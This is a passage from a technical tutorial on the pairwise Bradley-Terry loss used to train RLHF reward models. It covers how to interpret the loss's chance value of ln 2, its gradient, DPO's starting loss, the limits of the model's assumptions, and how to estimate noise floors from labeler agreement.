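# The pairwise preference loss for training reward models, and how to read its values

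## What a reward model does in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. Most people would struggle to write down what makes a summary or a piece of advice good, but they can usually tell which of two they like better. RLHF uses these choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a completion (text that a language model produces in answer to the prompt) and gives the completion a single score. Developers fit the reward model to pairs of completions by minimising the pairwise preference loss, also known as the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. They then train the language model to produce completions that score higher. The values of the preference loss are easy to misread without some idea of where the pairs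 come from and how the scores are used.

### The pipeline, with one example

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows a large pretrained model that correctly completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 and then runs on into senators, gambling law and the calendar. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example answers so that it learns to answer and stop. The result is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the policy is whatever chooses the actions, which in RLHF is the language model that writes the completions.

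*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reprints a Reddit post that we can use as an example prompt. A young man has his first date the next day, with a girl he met at a festival. They plan to cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and wants tips. The task is to summarise the post in a sentence or two. Completion A mentions a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and what to do. Completion B adds that it is his first date, that they are cycling there and that he is nervous and excited. In the original experiment, B came from a policy that had already been through RLHF, but here we assume that the starting policy wrote both.

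A labeler reads the post and the two summaries and picks one. Suppose she picks B because A leaves out that this is a first date. B is the chosen completion and A is the rejected one, and together with the prompt they make one preference pair. Another language model, given written instructions on how to judge, can do the same job for less money.

Next, the developers build the reward model, usually by adding a small layer with a single output, the score, to a copy of the instruction-tuned model. Before training, the score is meaningless, and A may well score higher than B. Training on thousands of pairs adjusts the weights so that chosen completions tend to score higher than rejected ones. Suppose the trained model gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.4. The reward difference, the chosen score minus the rejected score, is 0.8, which the loss formula converts into a predicted probability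 of about 69% that a labeler will prefer B.

Cross-entropy penalises a prediction of this kind by minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The labeler chose B, to which the model gave 69%, so the penalty is 0.37. If she had chosen A, to which the model gave 31%, the penalty would have been 1.17. The pairwise loss is the average of these penalties over all the pairs. A low loss on the training pairs can mean that the model has memorised them, so developers keep some pairs out of training. The loss on these held-out pairs shows whether the reward model has learned something that carries over to new text.

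The last step trains the policy. The policy writes a completion to an unlabeled prompt, such as another Reddit post, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring completions more likely. If the reward model has learned the labeler's preferences, the summaries gradually become less like A and more like B. Nobody has to read them during training, which saves money and lets a few tens of thousands of human judgements steer a training run that no team of labelers could follow. The developers can also collect new comparisons of the improved policy's completions, refit the reward model and train the policy again.

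A reward model's scores may be worthless for text very different from the completions in its training pairs. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), how far the policy's distribution over completions has moved from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty encourages the policy to produce varied outputs instead of collapsing onto one, and keeps its outputs close to the text on which the reward model was trained. If a policy is optimized too hard against its reward model, its scores can rise while its text gets worse, which is called overoptimization.

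Reward models are also useful without policy training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n completions to one prompt, and the developers keep the one the reward model scores highest. If A and B are the two samples for the beach post, best-of-2 returns B.

### Why labelers compare instead of rating

Asking the labeler to compare summaries, rather than score each one out of ten, avoids the need for a common scale. One person's seven is another person's five, and a single person's scores may drift over an afternoon. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons mainly because they found people far more consistent at comparing than at giving absolute scores.

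They also ran a test without human inconsistency. A program that knew the true reward replaced the labelers, and the researchers trained one reward model on its comparisons and another on the true reward totals. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robot tasks. On Atari games the two methods often performed quite differently, but neither was consistently better. The researchers suggest that this is because rewards in the robot tasks vary widely in size, which makes the exact totals hard to predict, whereas they had clipped the Atari rewards to little more than their sign. So in some settings comparisons are also easier for the network to learn, an advantage that would remain even if people gave perfectly consistent scores.

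A preference label records which of two summaries is better, but not by how much or whether both are excellent or dreadful. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero, so B's score of 1.2 is meaningful only when compared with another completion's score for the same post.

### From paired comparisons to InstructGPT

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical model in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Ernst Zermelo had worked on the same model in the 1920s to rank players in tournaments. The Elo rating used in chess is closely related, and Christiano and colleagues use it to explain their reward model. A difference in predicted reward gives the probability that a person prefers one piece of behaviour to another, just as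 a difference in Elo points gives the probability that one player beats another.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" extended learning rewards from human comparisons to deep reinforcement learning. Labelers watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots and chose the clip that looked better. With 700 comparisons, the trained agents nearly matched agents that had learned from the true reward on eight robot tasks. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

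OpenAI then applied the method to text. Lambert credits a 2019 paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, with settling much of the vocabulary that the field still uses. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used the method to train policies that summarize Reddit posts. They collected and released 64,832 comparisons, and evaluated their policies by asking people to choose between a policy's summary and one written by the post's author. People preferred the summary from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. Part of the gain came from length, since the RLHF policies had learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced the preference for the RLHF summaries by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about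 65% of the time.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the same steps from summarising to the full mix of requests that customers were sending to OpenAI's models, most of them for open-ended writing. They called the result InstructGPT. They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Their labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, InstructGPT won 85% of the comparisons. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, it described the training as the InstructGPT method with small changes in data collection, and the three stages became the standard recipe.

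### Where reward models stand in 2026

In the InstructGPT recipe, the preference signal came from one learned reward model. Developers now choose among several sources of reward, depending mostly on whether a program can check the answer. The evidence for this comes from groups that publish their recipes. As Lambert points out, the makers of the most complex models no longer release full details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the training of ChatGPT or Claude still uses a classic reward model.

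Training on mathematics and code has largely switched to automatic checkers. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward if the result is right. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that checkers are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can verify, while preference reward models apply almost anywhere but need labelled preferences and can be opaque. No checker can decide whether A or B is the better summary of the beach post, for example. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model whose recipe several later developers followed, was therefore trained with both. In Lambert's account, the long stage of training on reasoning problems used checkers, and a final stage added preference reward models for general requests.

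Some developers train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, using methods such as direct preference optimization, which appeared in 2023.

For open-ended requests, the main alternative to a reward model is a language model acting as a judge. In the simplest setup, developers give an existing model instructions and two completions and ask which is better. Many now also write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for that prompt, and combine the judge's verdicts on each criterion into one reward. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this approach is attractive because it provides a structured reward for tasks outside mathematics and code, but it depends strongly on the judge's quality.

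*Rubricon* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, using a reward that didn't rely on preference pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite graded the model's responses to 1,204 prompts from the medical test set HealthBench against machine-written rubrics. On 500 held-out prompts, the trained policy beat one trained with a rival method's rubrics at every checkpoint. The same Gemini model graded both the training and the final test. Both policies learned from rubrics, so the result leaves open whether either would beat one trained against a pairwise reward model.

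Other developers train a model specifically to judge answers. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict or score, whereas the classic kind, often called scalar, outputs only a number. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) uses checkers for tasks with definite criteria and generative reward models for the rest. The training data for these reward models comes from the assessments of a teacher model, which marks each answer from 1 to 10. These marks are absolute ratings, which Christiano and colleagues avoided, but they come from a model instead of a person.

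Researchers have not settled whether scalar or generative reward models judge better. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same book, writes that generative reward models tend to trail existing ones on benchmarks, but some results from 2026 are closer than that suggests. On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), a scalar model with 8 billion parameters scores 69.3 out of 100 overall and a generative one with 27 billion scores 69.0. The two judge about equally well, but the scalar model clearly takes less compute because it is less than a third of the size and doesn't write an assessment. Research interest has nonetheless shifted toward generative models. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) compares its own generative model with seven leading reward models, only one of which is scalar.

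*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) combines nearly all of these to train an open model. Rule-based checkers reward logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers handle science and mathematics, where they did 2.0% better on average than a standard answer-matching program. A judge scores research reports against a rubric. For tasks with no verifiable answer, a generative reward model compares the policy's completion with a fixed reference and estimates how likely the completion is to win. This reward model is itself trained on preference pairs, with a log-sigmoid loss much like the one for scalar reward models.

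## The pairwise loss, its gradient and its value at chance

In the beach post example, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 gave a 69% prediction and a penalty of 0.37. Both numbers follow from Bradley and Terry's model in a few lines of algebra. The same algebra gives the loss of a reward model that has learned nothing, the reference point for every other value.

### From latent strengths to a loss

Write p for a completion's latent strength, a positive number that nobody observes directly. The Bradley-Terry formula is then

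P(B beats A) = p_B / (p_B + p_A)

A network can output any number, including a negative one, so the reward model's score r stands for the logarithm of the strength. Substituting p = e^r and dividing top and bottom by B's strength gives

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)) = σ(r_B − r_A)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 correspond to strengths of e^1.2 ≈ 3.32 and e^0.4 ≈ 1.49, so the probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred is 3.32/(3.32 + 1.49), or about 69%. Ouyang and colleagues describe the difference between two scores as the log odds of preference, so a difference of 0.8 means odds of e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1.

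To fit the model, take N labelled pairs and write Δ for the reward difference in each. The model gives probability σ(Δ) to the label that the labeler actually chose. If the labels are independent of one another, the probability of the whole set is the product of these N values, and maximum likelihood means finding the weights that make the product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum. Dividing by N and changing the sign then gives a quantity to minimise:

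Loss = average of −log σ(Δ) over the pairs

The loss has to take the logarithm of each probability before averaging because, as Lambert points out, maximising the average probability is a different objective. Suppose one model gives two labels probabilities of 99% and 21%, and another gives them 60% and 58%. The first has a slightly higher average probability, but its loss is 0.785, compared with 0.528 for the second, because the 21% prediction raises the loss more than the 99% prediction lowers it.

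Some papers, including *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), write the loss as log(1 + e^−Δ) instead. This equals −log σ(Δ), because σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ). In code, a built-in log-sigmoid function is safer than computing σ and then its logarithm. At Δ = −200, single precision rounds σ to zero, which makes the loss infinite instead of 200.

Reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per item than a tournament. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, compare it with a chatbot leaderboard that ranked 130 language models from 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 for each model. A completion in a preference dataset typically appears in one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate its strength separately. The reward model therefore computes the score from the text, so what it learns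 from one pair can apply to others.

### Values of the loss

| Reward difference Δ | Predicted probability of the label, σ(Δ) | Loss | Gradient weight, 1 − σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

A model that gives both completions the same score assigns each label a probability of 50%, so its loss is −ln 0.5 = ln 2, about 0.693. This chance loss is the same for any set of pairs, whether the labels were chosen carefully or at random. The figure assumes natural logarithms, and with base 2 it would be exactly 1.

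Random scores give a higher average loss than equal scores, which give ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If a model's reward differences are +1 and −1 equally often, with no relation to the labels, its average loss is (0.313 + 1.313)/2 = 0.813. So a loss above 0.693 can come from scores unrelated to the labels, not only from a model that has learned the preferences backwards. A new reward model can start slightly above ln 2 because its output layer usually begins with random weights.

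The loss is also asymmetric around chance. A pair with Δ = −2 has a loss 1.43 above the chance value, while a pair with Δ = 2 has a loss only 0.57 below it. It therefore takes about two and a half correct predictions at Δ = 2 to offset one mistake at Δ = −2.

### The gradient

Training adjusts the weights according to the slope of the loss. Differentiating log(1 + e^−Δ) with respect to Δ gives

dLoss/dΔ = −e^−Δ / (1 + e^−Δ) = −(1 − σ(Δ))

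The minus sign means that increasing Δ lowers the loss. The size of the slope, shown in the last column of the table, is the probability the model gave to the opposite label. Because Δ is one score minus the other, the slopes for the chosen and rejected scores are equal in size and opposite in sign.

At chance every pair has a weight of 0.5, so obvious pairs, subtle ones and mislabelled ones all count equally at the start. The weights then spread out. A pair that the model orders correctly with Δ = 2 has a weight of 0.12 and hardly affects the next update, while a pair that it gets wrong by the same amount has a weight of 0.88. (The effect on the network also depends on how differently it represents the two completions.)

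The weight can't exceed 1, which limits the damage from any single wrong label. It also never reaches zero, so a model that already orders all its training pairs correctly can always reduce the training loss further by scaling up its scores.

When labelers disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite reward difference. Suppose many people compare A and B, and 70% choose B. The labels for B push the reward difference up and the labels for A push it down. These balance when 0.7 × (1 − σ) = 0.3 × σ, where σ is the predicted probability that B wins. This gives σ = 0.7, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.85. With enough labels, the size of the difference therefore reflects how many people agree. The disagreement also keeps even the best model's loss above zero.

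There is some evidence that the weighting matters in practice. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) applied the pairwise loss to a language model's own probabilities. The resulting gradient has the same weight, multiplied by a constant. When they removed the weight, so that training raised the probability of every chosen completion and lowered that of every rejected one regardless of Δ, the language model could degenerate.

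### Why a single score means nothing

Adding 10 to the scores of both A and B multiplies both strengths by e^10, so B's share stays at 69%. The loss and its gradient with respect to Δ also stay the same. The added constant can differ between prompts because each pair comes from a single prompt. A reward model could score every summary of the beach post around 0 and every summary of another post around 50 without changing its loss.

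Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences. They also lead to the same optimal policy when training maximises reward minus a KL penalty, because adding the same amount to the reward of every completion for a prompt doesn't change the differences between those rewards.

Developers often fix the offset anyway, to keep the numbers manageable. Ouyang and colleagues added a constant to the scores before reinforcement learning so that the example answers their labelers had written averaged zero. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues adjusted the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on completions from the starting language model.

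Unlike shifting the mean, changing the variance of the scores changes the loss. Doubling the scores of A and B doubles Δ to 1.6 and raises the predicted probability from 69% to 83%. A loss calculated on rescaled scores is therefore not comparable with the training loss, even though the ranking of the completions is the same.

### Chance values for other preference losses

The figure of 0.693 applies to a choice between two options. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four completions at a time and asked for the best, because judging extra completions takes little effort once a labeler has read the prompt. Their loss uses the softmax function, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to several options. The probability that a completion wins is its strength divided by the sum of all four strengths. (The formula printed in the paper is missing a minus sign.) A model that scores all four completions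 equally gives each a probability of 25%, so its loss is ln 4, or about 1.386. In general, the loss at chance for picking the best of K completions is ln K.

Labelers can also rank all K completions. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of K, then the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on until one is left. If all the scores are equal, each of the K! possible orders has probability 1/K!, so the loss at chance is ln(K!). Lambert says the early open models Starling 7B and 34B were trained with a loss of this kind. When K = 2, the Plackett-Luce loss reduces to the pairwise loss.

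The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine completions per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs and averaged the pairwise loss over them, so the loss at chance was still ln 2. Summing the loss over the pairs instead of averaging it gives a much larger number.

| Loss | Chance value | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, averaged over all pairs | ln 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
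| Pairwise, summed over all pairs | ln 2 × K(K − 1)/2 | 4.159 | 24.953 |
| Best of K | ln K | 1.386 | 2.197 |
| Full ranking | ln K! | 3.178 | 12.802 |

With four completions, the summed value is higher than the ranking value because the pairwise loss treats the six comparisons as separate choices. These have 64 possible combinations of answers, but only 24 form a consistent ranking.

Adding a margin term, a constant subtracted from Δ, changes the chance value of a pairwise loss. With a margin of 1, equal scores give a loss of 1.313. It's therefore worth checking which formula produced a reported loss before comparing it with 0.693.

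### Why DPO starts at exactly ln 2

Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimization (DPO) from the usual RLHF objective, which is to maximise reward minus β times the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy. The number β controls how strongly the penalty holds the policy in place. The best possible policy π for this objective takes the reference policy's probability for each completion, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and divides by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

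r = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to the completion. Z is a sum over every possible completion and is very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another, just like the constant added to A and B. The result is the ordinary pairwise loss with a new definition of the reward difference:

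Δ = β × [log(π / π_ref) for the chosen completion − log(π / π_ref) for the rejected one]

The implicit reward in DPO measures how much more likely a completion has become than it was under the reference. The reference is typically the same model that DPO fine-tunes, according to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024). In that case, the policy and the reference are identical at the first step, so the probability ratios for both completions are 1, their logarithms are 0, and Δ is 0 for every pair. The loss is then ln 2 regardless of the data, the quality of the model, or the value of β. By contrast, a reward model with a random output layer starts only near ln 2.

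The first loss value in a DPO log is therefore a useful check. It should be about 0.69, according to course notes from walkinglabs. A value far from that suggests that the policy and the reference are different models, or that the code computes their probabilities differently, for example because dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) is active in only one of them.

Later values depend heavily on β. When β is small, a substantial change in the policy may lower the loss only slightly below its value at chance. If β is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of B and halved that of A, the difference in log ratios is 1.386, but Δ is only 0.139 and the loss is 0.626.

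DPO is exactly equivalent to reward modelling only if the policy can represent any distribution over completions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that a policy with a limited number of parameters can express only some reward functions. This limit doesn't affect the loss's starting value, because the implicit reward is zero for every completion when the policy equals its reference.

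### What the model assumes about preferences

Sun and colleagues set out the assumptions behind the formula. Each completion has a fixed true quality. A labeler perceives that quality plus a personal bias and picks the completion with the higher total. The difference between a labeler's biases for the two completions follows a standard logistic distribution, which is where σ comes from. A Gaussian distribution would instead give a model that Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Sun and colleagues say the logistic curve was chosen because it fits data better and is mathematically more convenient, so the logistic assumption is probably the least troubling.

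The model also cannot represent ties, because the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A add up to one. A labeler who sees no difference has to pick a winner or skip the pair. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) is one attempt to change this.

A single scale of quality forces the log odds to add up. If 69% of labelers prefer B to A and 69% prefer C to B, both reward differences are 0.8. The difference between C and A must then be 1.6, which means that 83% must prefer C to A. Real labelers' preferences need not follow this rule, and the majority might even prefer A to C.

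*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a cycle with three people and three colours. Ana ranks them red, blue, green. Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each colour wins as many comparisons as it loses, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score, and its loss is exactly ln 2. A model that could set a separate probability for each pair would predict 67% for each majority choice and reach a loss of 0.637. The loss can therefore be at chance even when the preferences have a pattern, because a single score per colour cannot represent a cycle.

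In another of their examples there is no cycle, but the majority's favourite still loses. Two of five people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard RLHF effectively follows the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every option ranked below it. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so a policy trained this way would favour red.

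Fitting the Bradley-Terry model directly leads to the same order. If all five people judge every pair, the fitted scores predict that 58% prefer red to blue, when 60% actually prefer blue to red. Green causes the error because everyone ranks red above green, which raises red's score. Without green in the comparisons, the model would correctly predict 60% for blue. Similarly, the order in which a reward model ranks two completions can depend on which other completions the developers included.

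Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single winner with a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities over the options that no other set would beat in a majority vote. In the five-person example the lottery always picks blue, and in the three-person cycle it picks each colour a third of the time. They show that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates this rule. The colour examples prove that a single score can misrepresent a group, but they are constructed, so we can't infer from them how often this happens with ordinary preference data.

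Sun and colleagues defend reward models by arguing that they don't need to produce accurate probabilities. The scores are used to identify better completions, so they only have to rank completions in the order of their true quality. They call this order consistency. The Bradley-Terry loss is one way to pursue it. A simpler way is to train an ordinary classifier on individual completions labelled as winners or losers, then use its output before conversion to a probability as the score. They tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six base language models and report that the classifiers are an effective alternative.

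The argument works well against doubts about the logistic curve, since a somewhat wrong curve can still produce the right order. It doesn't resolve the problem of cycles, because Sun and colleagues assume that every completion has a true quality, and the three-colour example has no true order to preserve.

Best-of-n sampling depends only on which completion has the highest score, but policy training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the differences, because the optimal policy multiplies each completion's probability by e^(r/β). Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, which allows the policy to move further from its starting point. The loss also depends on the size of the differences. A reward model that orders every pair correctly, but always with a reward difference of 0.1, has a loss of 0.644, only slightly below chance.

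## Collecting pairs and estimating the lowest loss they allow

Disagreement between labelers keeps even the best reward model's loss on held-out pairs above zero. The lowest expected loss any model can reach on a set of pairs is their noise floor. Almost every choice developers make when collecting pairs affects this floor, and they can estimate it before training any model.

### Choosing the completions

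Both summaries of the beach post came from the starting policy, which is close to what OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparison data came from supervised models and some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Meta wanted more variety for its open chat models, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Its labelers wrote a prompt and then chose between completions from two versions of the model, sampled at different temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, so new pairs could come from the latest version of the policy.

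The two completions can differ greatly in quality or hardly at all. Meta's labelers also recorded how strongly they preferred the winner, so Meta could measure its reward models' accuracy separately for clear and close pairs:

| Labeler's stated preference | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
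| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

In these 2023 results, both models were only slightly better than chance on the closest pairs. Labelers agreed less often on close pairs too, so at least part of the drop in accuracy probably comes from the labels. The overall figures are near those in the "slightly better" row, so many of the pairs must have been close.

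There is also a theoretical argument for clear preferences. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) judge a reward model by its regret, the true reward lost by picking the completion it scores highest instead of the best one. Their upper limit on regret is proportional to the model's squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α), where α measures how clearly people prefer the best completion, from 0 (no assumption) to 1 (no noise). If the squared error is 0.001, raising it to that power gives 0.1 when α is 0 and approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1. The limit is lower for clear preferences because a small error in the scores can't change which completion scores highest when the best one is far ahead.

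The assumption covers every alternative to the best completion, so discarding close pairs from the training set doesn't make it true. Meta argued that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for improving the policy. But a policy that has already improved will often generate several completions of similar quality, and a reward model trained only on clear pairs has had little training in ranking them. Training on a mixture of clear and close pairs seems safer than training on either alone.

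### Choosing the labelers

OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, then trained them on detailed instructions. To check whether the reward model had learned only these people's tastes, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups, trained the model on data from four and tested it on the fifth. It predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%, so most of what it had learned applied to other people hired in the same way.

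The instructions given to labelers determine what a label means. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeler, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may answer consistently and still disagree with the others. Meta reduced one source of confusion by collecting helpfulness and safety preferences separately, with different guidelines, because detailed instructions for making a bomb can be both helpful and unsafe.

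AI labelers are cheaper than people, but they make different mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI judges can favour long answers that contain errors, while people get tired or stop paying attention. The order of the completions can influence both. In the human-labelled dataset from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. The researchers could not tell whether stronger models had written more of the second responses or whether labelers favoured the one they read last. They cite much larger position effects, between 25% and 75%, for GPT-4 and Claude as judges in 2023. Randomising the order prevents position from favouring one model's completions, and showing an AI judge each pair in both orders reveals how often its answer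 depends on the order.

An AI judge that always gives the same answer to the same pair produces labels with a noise floor of zero, so a reward model could reach a very low loss by learning the patterns in the judge's choices, good and bad. Running the judge twice on the same pairs measures only its consistency. To find out whether the judge's labels reflect what people want, developers have to compare them with human labels on a sample of pairs. In Meta's 2023 comparison, GPT-4 agreed with Meta's labelers on only 58.6% of helpfulness pairs, but newer judges have to be measured separately.

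### Ties and strength of preference

Wang and colleagues did not let labelers mark two responses as equally good, because they wanted to discourage noncommittal answers. Labelers could decline to choose only when both responses were too bad to compare. This approach has some support, since labelers consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

When two completions are equally good, a forced choice is equally likely to favor either one, so the lowest expected loss on that pair is 0.693. If 20% of the pairs are like this, they add 0.139 to the lowest average loss possible on the whole set.

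Developers who let labelers mark ties can drop the tied pairs, which lowers the minimum loss but removes evidence that some responses should have similar scores. They can instead keep each tie with a target probability of 50%, or use a model that treats a tie as a third outcome. Luo and colleagues mention two classic models of this kind, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970).

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats a tie as the middle level of a scale from "much worse" to "much better". Thresholds on the reward difference separate the levels, and the model learns these thresholds from the data. If the thresholds around a tie are −0.5 and 0.5, two completions with equal rewards tie with probability 24%, and a reward difference of 2 lowers this to 11%. The extra outcomes also change the chance value.

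Asking labelers how much better the chosen completion is takes little extra work. Meta used four levels, while Wang and colleagues used three in each direction. Some losses use the answer, and developers can also use it to break down accuracy by strength of preference, as Meta did. However, strength of preference is different from agreement between labelers. If every labeler says that B is slightly better than A, the label is perfectly predictable.

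### Calculating the noise floor

Suppose a randomly chosen labeler prefers B to A with probability q, and the reward model predicts that B wins with probability s. The label will be B with probability q, costing −log s, and A with probability 1 − q, costing −log(1 − s). The expected loss is therefore

−q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ s)

where

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

KL(q ‖ s) = q log(q/s) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − s))

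H(q) is the entropy of the label, a measure of how unpredictable it is. It doesn't depend on s, so training can't reduce it. Training can remove only the KL divergence, which is zero when s equals q and positive otherwise. The noise floor of a dataset is the average of H(q) over its pairs.

For example, if 73% of labelers prefer B to A and the model also predicts 73%, the expected loss is 0.583, which is the entropy of the labels. If the model predicts 90% instead, the divergence adds 0.115 and the expected loss rises to 0.699. This is slightly worse than the 0.693 it would get by predicting 50%, even though the model correctly ranks B above A.

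The table gives the floor when every label in a dataset follows the majority view with the same probability.

| Probability that a label follows the majority view | Noise floor | Reward difference at the floor | Chance that two labelers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 2.20 | 82% |
| 0.73 | 0.583 | 0.99 | 61% |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.41 | 52% |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 50% |

Developers can't observe q directly, but they can give a random sample of pairs to two labelers each and count how often they agree. If the labelers judge independently, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², because they can both choose B or both choose A. Setting this equal to the measured agreement rate a and solving gives

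q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73% between two labelers gives q ≈ 0.84 and a floor of about 0.44. Using 0.73 as q would give a floor of 0.583, which is much too high. The agreement rate is lower than q, the probability that a labeler follows the majority view, because either of the two labelers can depart from that view.

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which gives a floor of 0.416 at 75% agreement. Agreement would also be 75% if half the pairs were evenly split and the other half unanimous. The evenly split pairs would then contribute 0.693 each and the unanimous pairs 0, for an average of 0.347. For any agreement rate a, the floor lies between 2(1 − a) ln 2, when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and H(q), when all pairs are equally hard.

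Collecting a third label for each pair doesn't narrow the range. The probability that three labelers are unanimous is 1 − 3q(1 − q), and the probability that two agree is 1 − 2q(1 − q), so the average of one over all pairs determines the average of the other. Four labels do narrow it. If two labelers agree 75% of the time, four labelers split two against two on 9% of pairs when all pairs are equally hard, and on 19% when half are coin flips and labelers always agree on the rest.

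The sample also has to be large enough. With 400 pairs, a measured agreement of 73% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the equal-difficulty floor could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.49. With 2,000 pairs, the margin is about 2 points. Averaging the entropy of the observed votes instead of using the formula gives a floor that is far too low when each pair has only two labels. Every pair on which the labelers happen to agree counts as perfectly certain, so 73% agreement would give a floor of 0.187, half the lowest value possible at that agreement rate.

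The floor applies to any model, including one that isn't limited to a single score per completion. If preferences form a cycle, as with the three colours, the best reward model's loss will stay above the floor.

### Whether to collect several labels per pair

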